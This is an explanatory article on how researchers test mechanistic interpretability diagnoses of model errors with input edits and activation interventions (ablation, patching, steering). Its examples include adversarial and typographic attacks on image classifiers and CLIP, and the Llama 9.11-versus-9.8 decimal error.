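# Testing mechanistic diagnoses of AI failures with edited inputs and activations

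## What a failure diagnosis claims and how it can be tested

A failure diagnosis is a claim about why an AI model made a particular error, based on the internal computation that led to it. Such diagnoses come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, in which an image classifier could mistake a whale for a shark when the picture included a baseball, because one internal detector responded both to a shark's teeth and to the ball's red stitching.

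Researchers usually diagnose a failure by looking inside the model, but observation alone can't establish a cause. A detector may be active every time the model goes wrong and still contribute nothing to the error. To test a diagnosis, researchers change the input to remove the supposed cause, or change the model's internal numbers directly, and see whether the error goes away. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the current wave of internal experiments to 2017 and 2018 in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024). The practice spread after 2020, when *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced a way to score how much individual neurons in a language model contribute to gender bias.

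### What researchers find inside a model

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Each entry in the list is a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A feature is a neuron or direction that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being a date.

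Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt activations lose some information, so a diagnosis based on SAE features can miss whatever was lost. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt from 16 million features and performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

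An attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular output. A common method multiplies the feature's activity by the rate at which the output would change if that activity rose slightly. This method assumes that the rate stays the same for large changes in activity. That assumption is sometimes badly wrong, so a high attribution is only a reason to suspect the feature.

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their diagram of the circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The diagram describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested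 it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Three claims in one diagnosis

Take an invented case. A model answers questions like "An item costs 12.05 and the customer pays 20.00. How much change is due?" and often gets the change wrong. Researchers look inside and find that a feature which normally responds to dates is strongly active on "12.05", which could also mean 12 May. They conclude that the model misreads prices as dates. That short diagnosis makes three claims:

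- The date feature responds to prices in this format, although it normally stands for dates.
- The date feature's activity drives the wrong answers.
- Writing the price in a format that doesn't look like a date will therefore remove the error.

There is good evidence that a feature can respond to something without affecting the answer. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted. The researchers then moved neuron activations from one prompt to another in tasks where the right answer depended on the concept described. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concept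 through to the answer.

One problem is that people label features by what activates them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and, when amplified, pushes the model's text towards war. It takes both facts to see that the feature probably promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers gave a judge model a description of a feature and asked it to pick out the text produced by amplifying that feature from texts produced by amplifying two random ones. The judge generally did better with descriptions based on the feature's effect on outputs than with descriptions based on the inputs that activate it.

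The same gap appears when researchers try to correct errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports on 400 cases given to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, some containing a hazard that the model should have flagged. An SAE yielded 3,695 features with a statistically significant association with the hazard cases. When researchers raised the top 20 to the level they had in hazards the model caught, this corrected none of the 79 it had missed. Changing random features also corrected none. The SAE may be part of the problem, since it was not very sparse: on average, nearly a tenth of its features were active on every token (a word or piece of a word). Still, the association alone would have made the diagnosis look very well supported.

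### Editing the input and editing the activations

An input counterfactual is a copy of the input with one suspected cause changed and the rest kept the same. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest value the function could return. After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", with the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

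The error also occurred with the names "upper" and "lower", which suggest a range just as "max" and "min" do, so renaming alone was not enough to prevent it. This renaming serves as a matched control, an edit of the same size and kind that should make little difference if the diagnosis is right.

An input counterfactual tests whether changing the suspected property removes the error. It can't show how the property acts inside the model. The parameter names, for example, might act through one feature or hundreds. Karvonen and colleagues likewise describe their explanations as claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

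An activation intervention is any direct change to the activations during a run. Researchers use it to test whether a particular feature causes the error. It has three main forms.

**Ablation** sets chosen activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, to see what depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero is not a special value for the model's activations.

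**Activation patching** copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For instance, researchers run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save one layer's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite that layer's activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts have the same language, grammar and type of answer, so a shift in the answer suggests that the copied activations carry information about the landmark. Ablation is less specific, because it removes everything the activations carried.

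**Steering** strengthens or weakens a feature during a run. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement of Texas with California was a form of steering.

None of these interventions shows which part of the input activated the feature. In the invented case, ablating the date feature might fix the errors even if the word "due", and not the price, had activated the feature. To learn what the feature responds to, researchers have to vary the input and record the feature's activity.

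### Necessity and sufficiency

If removing the date feature's activity removes the error, the activity was necessary for the error. If adding the activity to a prompt that the model handles correctly produces the error, the activity was sufficient. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which requires both that the effect occurs if the cause does and that it doesn't occur if the cause doesn't.

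Activation patching can test whether the date feature's activity is necessary or sufficient for the error. To test necessity, researchers copy that activity from a run with the correct answer into a run with the wrong one and see whether the error disappears. To test sufficiency, they copy it from the wrong run into the correct one and see whether the error appears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, and they use logic gates to explain why.

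Suppose the model gets the change wrong only when the date feature and a feature for lengths of time are both active (an AND gate). Removing either feature then fixes the error, but adding the date feature alone doesn't cause it. Now suppose a date feature and a feature for software version numbers are both active on "12.05", and either is enough to cause the error (an OR gate). Adding either one to a run the model gets right then produces the error, but removing only one doesn't fix it, because the other is still active. A researcher who ran only the removal experiment or only the addition experiment could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature plays no part in the error.

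Something like the OR gate occurs in real models. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In a typical case, a patching experiment shows one way of changing a behaviour, and the paper describes it as "the" mechanism for that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues also set a stricter standard for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda do, because they define it for a specific input, and an average over many prompts can't establish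 that. This matters particularly for failure diagnoses, since someone who asks why a model made an error usually has one error in mind.

### A worked example

The table below continues the case of the misread prices, using invented numbers. It covers 200 hypothetical prompts like the one about change, each with a price that could be read as a date. The targeted rewrite turns the price into words, so that "12.05" becomes "12 dollars and 5 cents". The control rewrite does the same to the payment, so that "20.00" becomes "20 dollars and 0 cents", and leaves the price unchanged.

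| Condition (invented figures) | Average activity of the date feature | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 8.0 | 60% |
| Targeted rewrite: price in words | 0.5 | 12% |
| Control rewrite: payment in words | 7.9 | 57% |
| Original prompts, date feature ablated | 0 | 20% |
| Original prompts, random features ablated | 8.0 | 58% |
| Targeted rewrite, date feature steered back up | 8.0 | 45% |

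A diagnosis survives a test when the change it predicts appears and is larger than the change produced by matched controls. The diagnosis that the model misreads prices survives two such tests. Writing the price in words lowers the error rate by 48 percentage points, while writing the payment in words lowers it by only 3, so the format of the price matters and rewording alone has very little effect. Ablating the date feature lowers the error rate by 40 points, compared with 2 points for ablating random features of similar activity.

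Those results bear on whether the date feature is necessary for the errors. To test whether it is sufficient, the researchers take the rewritten prompts, which the model mostly gets right, and steer the feature back up to its original level. The error rate rises from 12% to 45%.

A fifth of the answers stay wrong with the date feature switched off, so the diagnosis doesn't explain all the errors.

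### When the two edits disagree

Real results are seldom this tidy, and an input edit may succeed where an activation edit fails, or the reverse. There are four combinations.

| Does the input edit remove the error? | Does the activation edit remove it? | What this implies for the misread prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The price format and the date feature both contribute to the error. The diagnosis survives if the rewrite also lowers the feature's activity. |
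| Yes | No | The price format matters, but the date feature is not the only route. It may play no part at all, or other components may take over when it is off. |
| No | Yes | The date feature drives the error, but something other than the price format activates it, or the rewrite failed to turn it off. |
| No | No | Nothing supports the diagnosis. It may be wrong, or the error may have several causes, each enough by itself. |

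Two edits may both succeed for unrelated reasons. Suppose the model is simply better at arithmetic when it sees the words "dollars" and "cents", with the date feature as active as before, and ablating that feature helps for some other reason. Both tests would come out as the diagnosis predicts, but the explanation connecting them would be false. Recording the feature's activity on the rewritten prompts would reveal this. In the invented table, the activity falls from 8.0 to 0.5 when the price is written in words and barely changes when the payment is written in words.

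The same check helps to interpret an input edit that fails to stop the errors. If the date feature is still at 8.0, the rewrite did not remove the supposed cause, so the diagnosis is still untested. If the feature has dropped to 0.5, the continuing errors are strong evidence against the diagnosis, unless a second cause produces them once the first is removed.

A drop in activity doesn't prove that the drop fixed the error, though. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* offers a way to check this by dividing the effect of an input edit into an indirect part, which passes through a chosen neuron, and a direct part, which bypasses it. To measure the direct part, researchers edit the input but hold the neuron at the value it had on the original input.

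The last row of the invented table is an experiment of this kind. With the price in words and the date feature held at 8.0, the error rate is 45%, so 15 of the 48 points of improvement occur even when the feature's activity doesn't change. The other 33 appear only when its activity is allowed to fall. Ablating the feature on the original prompts gave a somewhat higher estimate, 40 points. The two estimates needn't agree, because a feature's effect can depend on what else is in the prompt. On either estimate, most of the improvement comes from the drop in the date feature's activity.

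## Image edits designed from a vision network's features

Researchers found an odd feature inside an image classifier before they made a picture that would trigger its confusion between whales and sharks. This order is unusual, but much of the later work on image models follows it. The edit usually adds the supposed cause to a picture that the model gets right, whereas rewriting the prices in the invented example removed it from prompts that the model got wrong.

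### Pictures pasted into photographs

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They grouped similar activations, generated an icon showing what each group represents, and estimated how strongly each group supported each class. To compare two classes, they arranged the icons by which class the group supported more.

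When the researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one icon on the scuba side was round, shiny and metallic, and had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. The detector for shark mouths had a similar second role, and in a later layer its strongest attribution was to "baseball".

If these diagnoses are right, pasting a picture of the wrong object into a photograph should change the network's answer. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball". Pasting a picture that matched the metallic icon into a snorkelling photograph had much the same effect.

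In the third example, noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan", so the researchers pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. This lowered the network's confidence in "frying pan", but the effect was smaller than with the other patches. They pointed out that the noodle icon had a smaller difference in attribution between the two classes. That fits the diagnosis, although they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Noodles don't look like a wok, so they also suspected that the network had learned the association from its training photographs, which probably showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

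The researchers then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 photographs of the starting class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs. Choosing the best of four corners and the most effective size raised this to about half, though some of that rise comes from having more attempts. The photographs were from ImageNet's training set, so the rates could differ on new ones.

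A patch also covers part of the whale, which might be enough to switch the network's output to its second-ranked class. The researchers therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise. This comparison controls for the covering, but it can't show which property of the baseball matters. According to the diagnosis, it is the red stitching. A plain white ball of the same size would be a more closely matched control, and if it worked as well as the baseball, the stitching would be irrelevant.

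The researchers made modest claims for the method. They had tested one model, many pairs of classes yielded no such patch, and patches that a computer optimises directly work far more reliably. They were interested in the method because a person could use an understanding of the network to design the patches.

### Written words as patches

Two years later, similar reasoning produced a much stronger edit. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. One of them, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". If this neuron drives the answer "piggy bank", writing dollar signs on a photograph of something else should make CLIP give that answer. This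 worked on a photograph of a dog. Handwritten labels on everyday objects often fooled the model too. The researchers named these edits typographic attacks.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measures how often the attacks work on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers printed a short text at the same eight positions on each photograph, changing 7–8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the top answer to the intended label.

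| Text on the photograph | Intended label | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | searching through class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

A noise control matters less here than it did for whales and sharks, which are easy to confuse, because covering part of a random photograph would rarely make CLIP label it a piggy bank. But "shark" came from a search that involved no neurons, and it worked better than two of the three texts found using neurons. The results are strong evidence that CLIP treats a written word as a sign of the thing it names, but weaker evidence about any single neuron, because other neurons may also contribute to the effect of "$$$" on the answer.

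*Dyslexify* (2025) tested the broader diagnosis by editing activations. It located a set of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the image) that pass written text on to the position where CLIP forms its summary of the picture. Disabling these heads improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. The heads are therefore necessary for many of the errors. Because adding text to images also causes the errors, the diagnosis is one of the better-supported ones for an image model.

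Other vision-language models share CLIP's weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

### From generated patches to an automated search

The baseball patch depended on a person noticing an odd icon. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used a computer to find candidate features. They adjusted the activations inside an image generator until it produced patches that made a classifier mistake one class for another. Patches that made it mistake bees for flies, for example, tended to contain coloured circles.

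The coloured circles in the optimised patch may be why the network classifies a bee as a fly, but the patch may also contain fine patterns that people overlook, and those could be the cause instead. To test this, the researchers pasted a traffic light, an everyday object with similar circles, into photographs of bees. In one photograph, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". An ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the hidden patterns of an optimised patch, so this result is good evidence that the visible circles matter.

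The evidence also comes from a small and favourable sample. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures, and they showed the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted picture had the largest effect. They described the evaluation as a proof of concept.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the rest of the search. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), starts from a source class and a target class and takes four steps:

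1. Generate 30 artificial patches that make the network mistake the source class for the target class, and keep the best ten.
2. Run these patches and about 265,000 natural images through the network, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Pick the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the artificial patches, leaving out any image for which the target class is among the network's ten likeliest answers.
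4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

The search found working patches for all nine attacks of this kind that the researchers knew of from earlier papers. They left out one of the four attacks that the 2021 study had tried. It was supposed to turn traffic lights into flies but did not produce the intended error. The 2021 study itself had not claimed that those examples worked. One failure in four attempts is too little data to estimate a failure rate, but it is a reminder that published attacks are mostly the ones that succeeded.

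SNAFUE gives a better idea of the rate because it reports every attempt. The researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most easily confused it with, and kept ten natural patches for each pair.

| Patches tested | Number | Worked on at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural patches, similar classes | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Best natural patch for each pair of similar classes | 5,000 | 19.3% (963 patches; the paper prints 19.5%) |
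| Control: patches cut from photographs of the target class | not stated | 10.4% |
| Natural patches, unrelated classes | 1,000 | 0.1% (1 patch) |

The natural patches' success rate of 6.9% is good compared with that of the control patches, which showed the target class itself. After the same screening, only 10.4% of the control patches reached the same standard. A small picture in a random position rarely overrides the main object, even when it shows the target class. Both rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have scored the patches on the same 50 photographs they used to choose them.

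Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Adding a cat changes the network's answer from "envelope" to "carton", presumably because so many photographs show cats in cardboard boxes. Adding young children changes "bicycle built for two" to "tricycle". The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. They attribute others to the way the network represents images, such as when black and white birds make it answer "killer whale".

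The results for unrelated classes were much worse. The researchers chose ten kinds of clothing and ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs, because confusing people with traffic could be dangerous. Only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked on at least one. The artificial patches usually worked on more than half, so the network was easy to fool, but the search seldom found a natural object that fooled it in the same way. The library may not have contained the right objects, or the artificial patches may rely on patterns that no ordinary object has. In the second case, describing what the patches look like would misdiagnose the failure.

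Even a successful set of patches can leave the cause unclear. For one pair of dog breeds, redbone and vizsla, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared in several patches. The researchers could not tell by looking which of these mattered. To find out, they would have to edit the patches, for instance by replacing the grass and leaving the animal unchanged.

### Concepts that share a neuron

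A pasted patch tests one suspected confusion at a time. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found a way to read many suspected confusions directly from the model. They started with CLIP neurons that have several meanings, such as one that pushes the model's output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

Other neurons tend to compensate when one is ablated, so the researchers instead calculated a neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the output through the later attention heads. For any one neuron, this effect is significant in fewer than 2% of images, and it points in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the researchers could describe that direction as a combination of words.

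To make pictures of a dog that CLIP would label as a deer, the researchers picked the 100 neurons that did most to separate the two classes and listed the words most strongly tied to those neurons. They told a language model to write scenes that combined a dog with some of these words and to leave out anything related to deer. An image generator drew the scenes, and the researchers removed by hand any picture that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

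They compared the result with three other ways of choosing the words. One used 100 random neurons. Another took the words closest to the difference between the two classes in CLIP's representation, without using neurons. The third described each neuron by what changes when it is ablated. The table gives how many pictures in 100 fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three repeats.

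| Object in the picture → label given | Random neurons | Words closest to the class difference | Ablation effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

The second-order method did best in every task. Its lead is clear for dogs and deer, but within the variation between repeats for birds and frogs. The other methods are better matched controls than a patch of noise, because every method used the same language model and image generator. In every task, most of the pictures did not fool the model.

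These pictures are also less controlled than a pasted patch, because each is a new scene with no original that differs from it in only one respect. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the method of choosing words than for any particular diagnosis. If the network classifies a dog in an odd setting as a deer, the setting may matter as much as the concept that shares a neuron with "deer".

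Neurons may serve several concepts because models have more concepts than neurons. If so, models that represent more concepts with the same number of neurons should be easier to fool. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this in very small models and found a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features per activation dimension and how easy the model was to fool. This makes the explanation plausible, although networks like CLIP are far more complicated.

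### Added causes and existing errors

When a pasted patch changes the answer and a matched control doesn't, the patch's content is enough to cause the error in that kind of picture. But the patch seldom explains the errors a model already makes. Few photographs of whales include a baseball, so the ball can't be why InceptionV1 sometimes mistakes an ordinary whale for a shark, though the detector behind the baseball attack might be. To find out, researchers would have to check that the detector is active on the misclassified whales, then remove whatever activates it or ablate the detector.

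Studies of attacks usually use only photographs that the model already classifies correctly. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) followed this convention when it tested 579 texts on a version of CLIP. Every error counted is therefore a result of the attack, but the success rates don't measure the model's existing errors.

A study from the same month as the activation atlases did remove a suspected cause from its pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two accurate classifiers trained on the same photographs: a deep network and a classifier built with an older technique called Fisher vectors. They computed heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to the answer "horse". The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted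 the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

The researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, and the older classifier became much less confident that they showed horses. The deep network's answers barely changed, so the cut had not damaged the picture of the horse. When the researchers added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". This diagnosis has better support than the one about baseballs because the researchers both removed and added the tag and tested a second model for comparison, even though they did not intervene on the classifier's internals.

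The same study shows how easily people can miss a cause. The deep network also used a shortcut, partly recognising aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the researchers' software added to make photographs square. The researchers didn't notice this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, but found it when they grouped the heatmaps automatically. Changing the type of padding then strongly affected the network's answers.

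Still, removing the tag made the classifier less certain of correct answers and didn't correct any errors. The classifier was right about these horses for a bad reason. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. In photographs without tags, the classifier may fail to recognise a horse.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can describe where a model's real errors occur, which is a simpler skill than explaining them. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, sorted the photographs into groups with many errors, and a baseline drew misclassified photographs at random. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photographs from each group and described the kind of picture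 on which the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough photographs to check, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

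A description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups that the algorithms produced. The researchers suggest this happens because an algorithm that looks for errors may collect the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model gets wrong and leave out the many that it gets right. The group then looks coherent, but the obvious description of it is false. Participants also often disagreed about what a group showed. All three who looked at a group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

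These descriptions were based on photographs, not on information about the model's internals, so 51% is not an estimate of how often mechanistic diagnoses hold up when tested. But a failure diagnosis usually includes a similar claim about which inputs cause the failure. Someone who names what the pictures that most activate a feature have in common could make the same mistake as the students.

### Image edits in 2025 and 2026

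Researchers have recently automated more of the testing as well as the search. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe a language-model agent that proposes what a vision model relies on, tests this by generating and editing pictures, and reaches a conclusion. To check the conclusion, a second language model writes prompts for new pictures, some with the suspected property and some without it. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too similar, the agent has to revise its conclusion.

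In one run, the agent first concluded that a model was better at recognising teddy bears in educational settings. It changed this diagnosis after testing new pictures, because those of children playing with the bear scored highest. It also found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Besides these ordinary models, the researchers tested the agent on 130 models with a known reliance built in.

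Each round uses new pictures, so a conclusion can't pass merely by fitting the pictures that suggested it. This addresses the problem that Johnson and colleagues found. An agent with up to ten attempts may occasionally pass by luck, though most runs needed only two to four.

Generated edits can introduce unintended changes, a problem that pasted pictures didn't have. An image editor that removes a crosswalk may also alter the light or the texture of the road. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which researchers run a picture through the editor without requesting any change and check what changed. If the model's answer also changes on these copies, the editor may be responsible for part of the effect.

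Other studies have returned to the model's internals, using sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Researchers usually interpret a vision feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. But vision transformers, now common in this field, mix information from across the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the active patch is often not the one that caused the activity, so it is easy to edit the wrong part of an image. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose. The researchers traced which patches caused a feature's activity, and found that inserting those patches restored or suppressed the feature more effectively than inserting the patches where it was most active.

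*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar spread of information in an aircraft classifier. Blurring the regions that SAE features picked out weakened the classifier's answer more than blurring random regions did. The difference was larger when the researchers also blurred the surrounding patches. They concluded that a single feature is not necessarily a clean cause of the answer.

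Ablation can test the same features directly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the circuit for one image, found a graffiti feature that contributed to the answer, and ablated it. This reduced the model's reliance on graffiti in other images of the class almost as well as an existing correction method.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combined edits to activations with edits to inputs. Their method changes one SAE feature in a network's representation of a photograph, and an image generator draws a new picture to match the changed representation. The researchers then give this picture to the classifier under study. If the classifier's answer changes, they have a picture that shows what the feature means and evidence that the feature affects the decision.

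They tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. The feature that was most active on these photographs responded to trains in general, so it didn't help explain how the classifier separates the two. When they ranked the features by how many verified changes of answer each one produced, railway tracks came near the top with 40. Graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars, also ranked near the top. The tracks feature had been automatically labelled "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a track receding into the distance, not for rails elsewhere in the picture.

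Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier with the edited pictures so that it would rely less on this view. Its average accuracy across freight and passenger cars, with and without the tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, eliminating about a fifth of its errors. Unlike the errors caused by pasting in a baseball, these were mistakes the classifier was already making. Retraining on extra pictures can improve accuracy for other reasons, so a matched control would apply the same procedure to a feature unrelated to the decision.

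## Two diagnoses of why Llama said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024, people found that several leading language models compared decimals incorrectly. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) traces the discovery to a Chinese singing contest. One singer had beaten another by 13.8% of the online vote to 13.11%, and some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number. When people asked chatbots similar questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

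9.9 is larger than 9.11 because it equals 9.90. Newer models get this right. All four models polled in Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly. The old error is still worth studying because researchers have proposed two quite different internal causes for it in the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested both by changing the model's activations. The model also made this error without researchers inducing it, unlike most of the errors studied in image classifiers.

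### Neurons for Bible verses and dates

In *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*, a demonstration released in October 2024 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, Meng, Huang and colleagues proposed that Llama says 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because it treats the numbers as Bible verses or dates rather than as decimals. Llama's answer would make sense under either reading, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September.

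Monitor is a tool that lists the neurons active in Llama while it processes a prompt, with a short description of each. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained a language model to write such descriptions for every neuron in Llama. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

Most of the many active neurons have nothing to do with the error. Monitor narrows the list by estimating each neuron's attribution to the answer. It also groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters and highlights clusters that seem out of place. In a question about decimals, clusters for Bible verses, dates and the September 11 attacks stood out, a pattern that a person reading the neurons one by one could easily have missed. Such clusters suggest possible causes of the error but don't confirm them.

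To test the diagnosis, Meng and colleagues gave Llama 1,280 comparisons and set 500 neurons to zero at a time.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set: verses, dates and the September 11 attacks | 77% in the text, 79% in the table |

The untouched model was barely better than guessing, which would give about 50%. Ablating the Bible-verse neurons removed nearly half of its errors. With 1,280 comparisons, a gain of 21 percentage points is far too large to be chance, and ablating random neurons changed accuracy by two points at most. Also ablating the neurons for dates and the September 11 attacks added between one and three points, so the association with the attacks seems to explain little that the verses don't.

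The researchers themselves pointed out three weaknesses. The first is that neurons related to climbing also fired on the numbers, but ablating them made no real difference. Climbers grade routes with numbers such as 5.9 and 5.11, where 5.11 is harder, so by the logic of the diagnosis these neurons could have caused the same mistake. The climbing neurons are also a better control than the random ones because they were active on these prompts. Many of the random neurons were probably almost inactive, so setting them to zero would have changed very little.

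The second weakness is that the verse neurons might interfere with the comparison without supplying an order in which 11 comes after 8. Ablating them would help in that case too. Pairs such as 9.8 and 9.3 could separate the two possibilities, because the larger decimal is also the later verse. Provided the model makes some errors on these pairs, ablation should improve accuracy if the neurons only interfere, but not if they supply the order of verses.

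The third is that the same examples were used to find and test the neurons, so the gain on new comparisons could be smaller. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in model mathematics, had a safer design. For one model, the researchers used 44 cases to look for causes and held back another 147. They also tested control components from the middle of their rankings alongside the main suspected components. Switching off all the attention in a suspected layer fixed none of the cases in either set.

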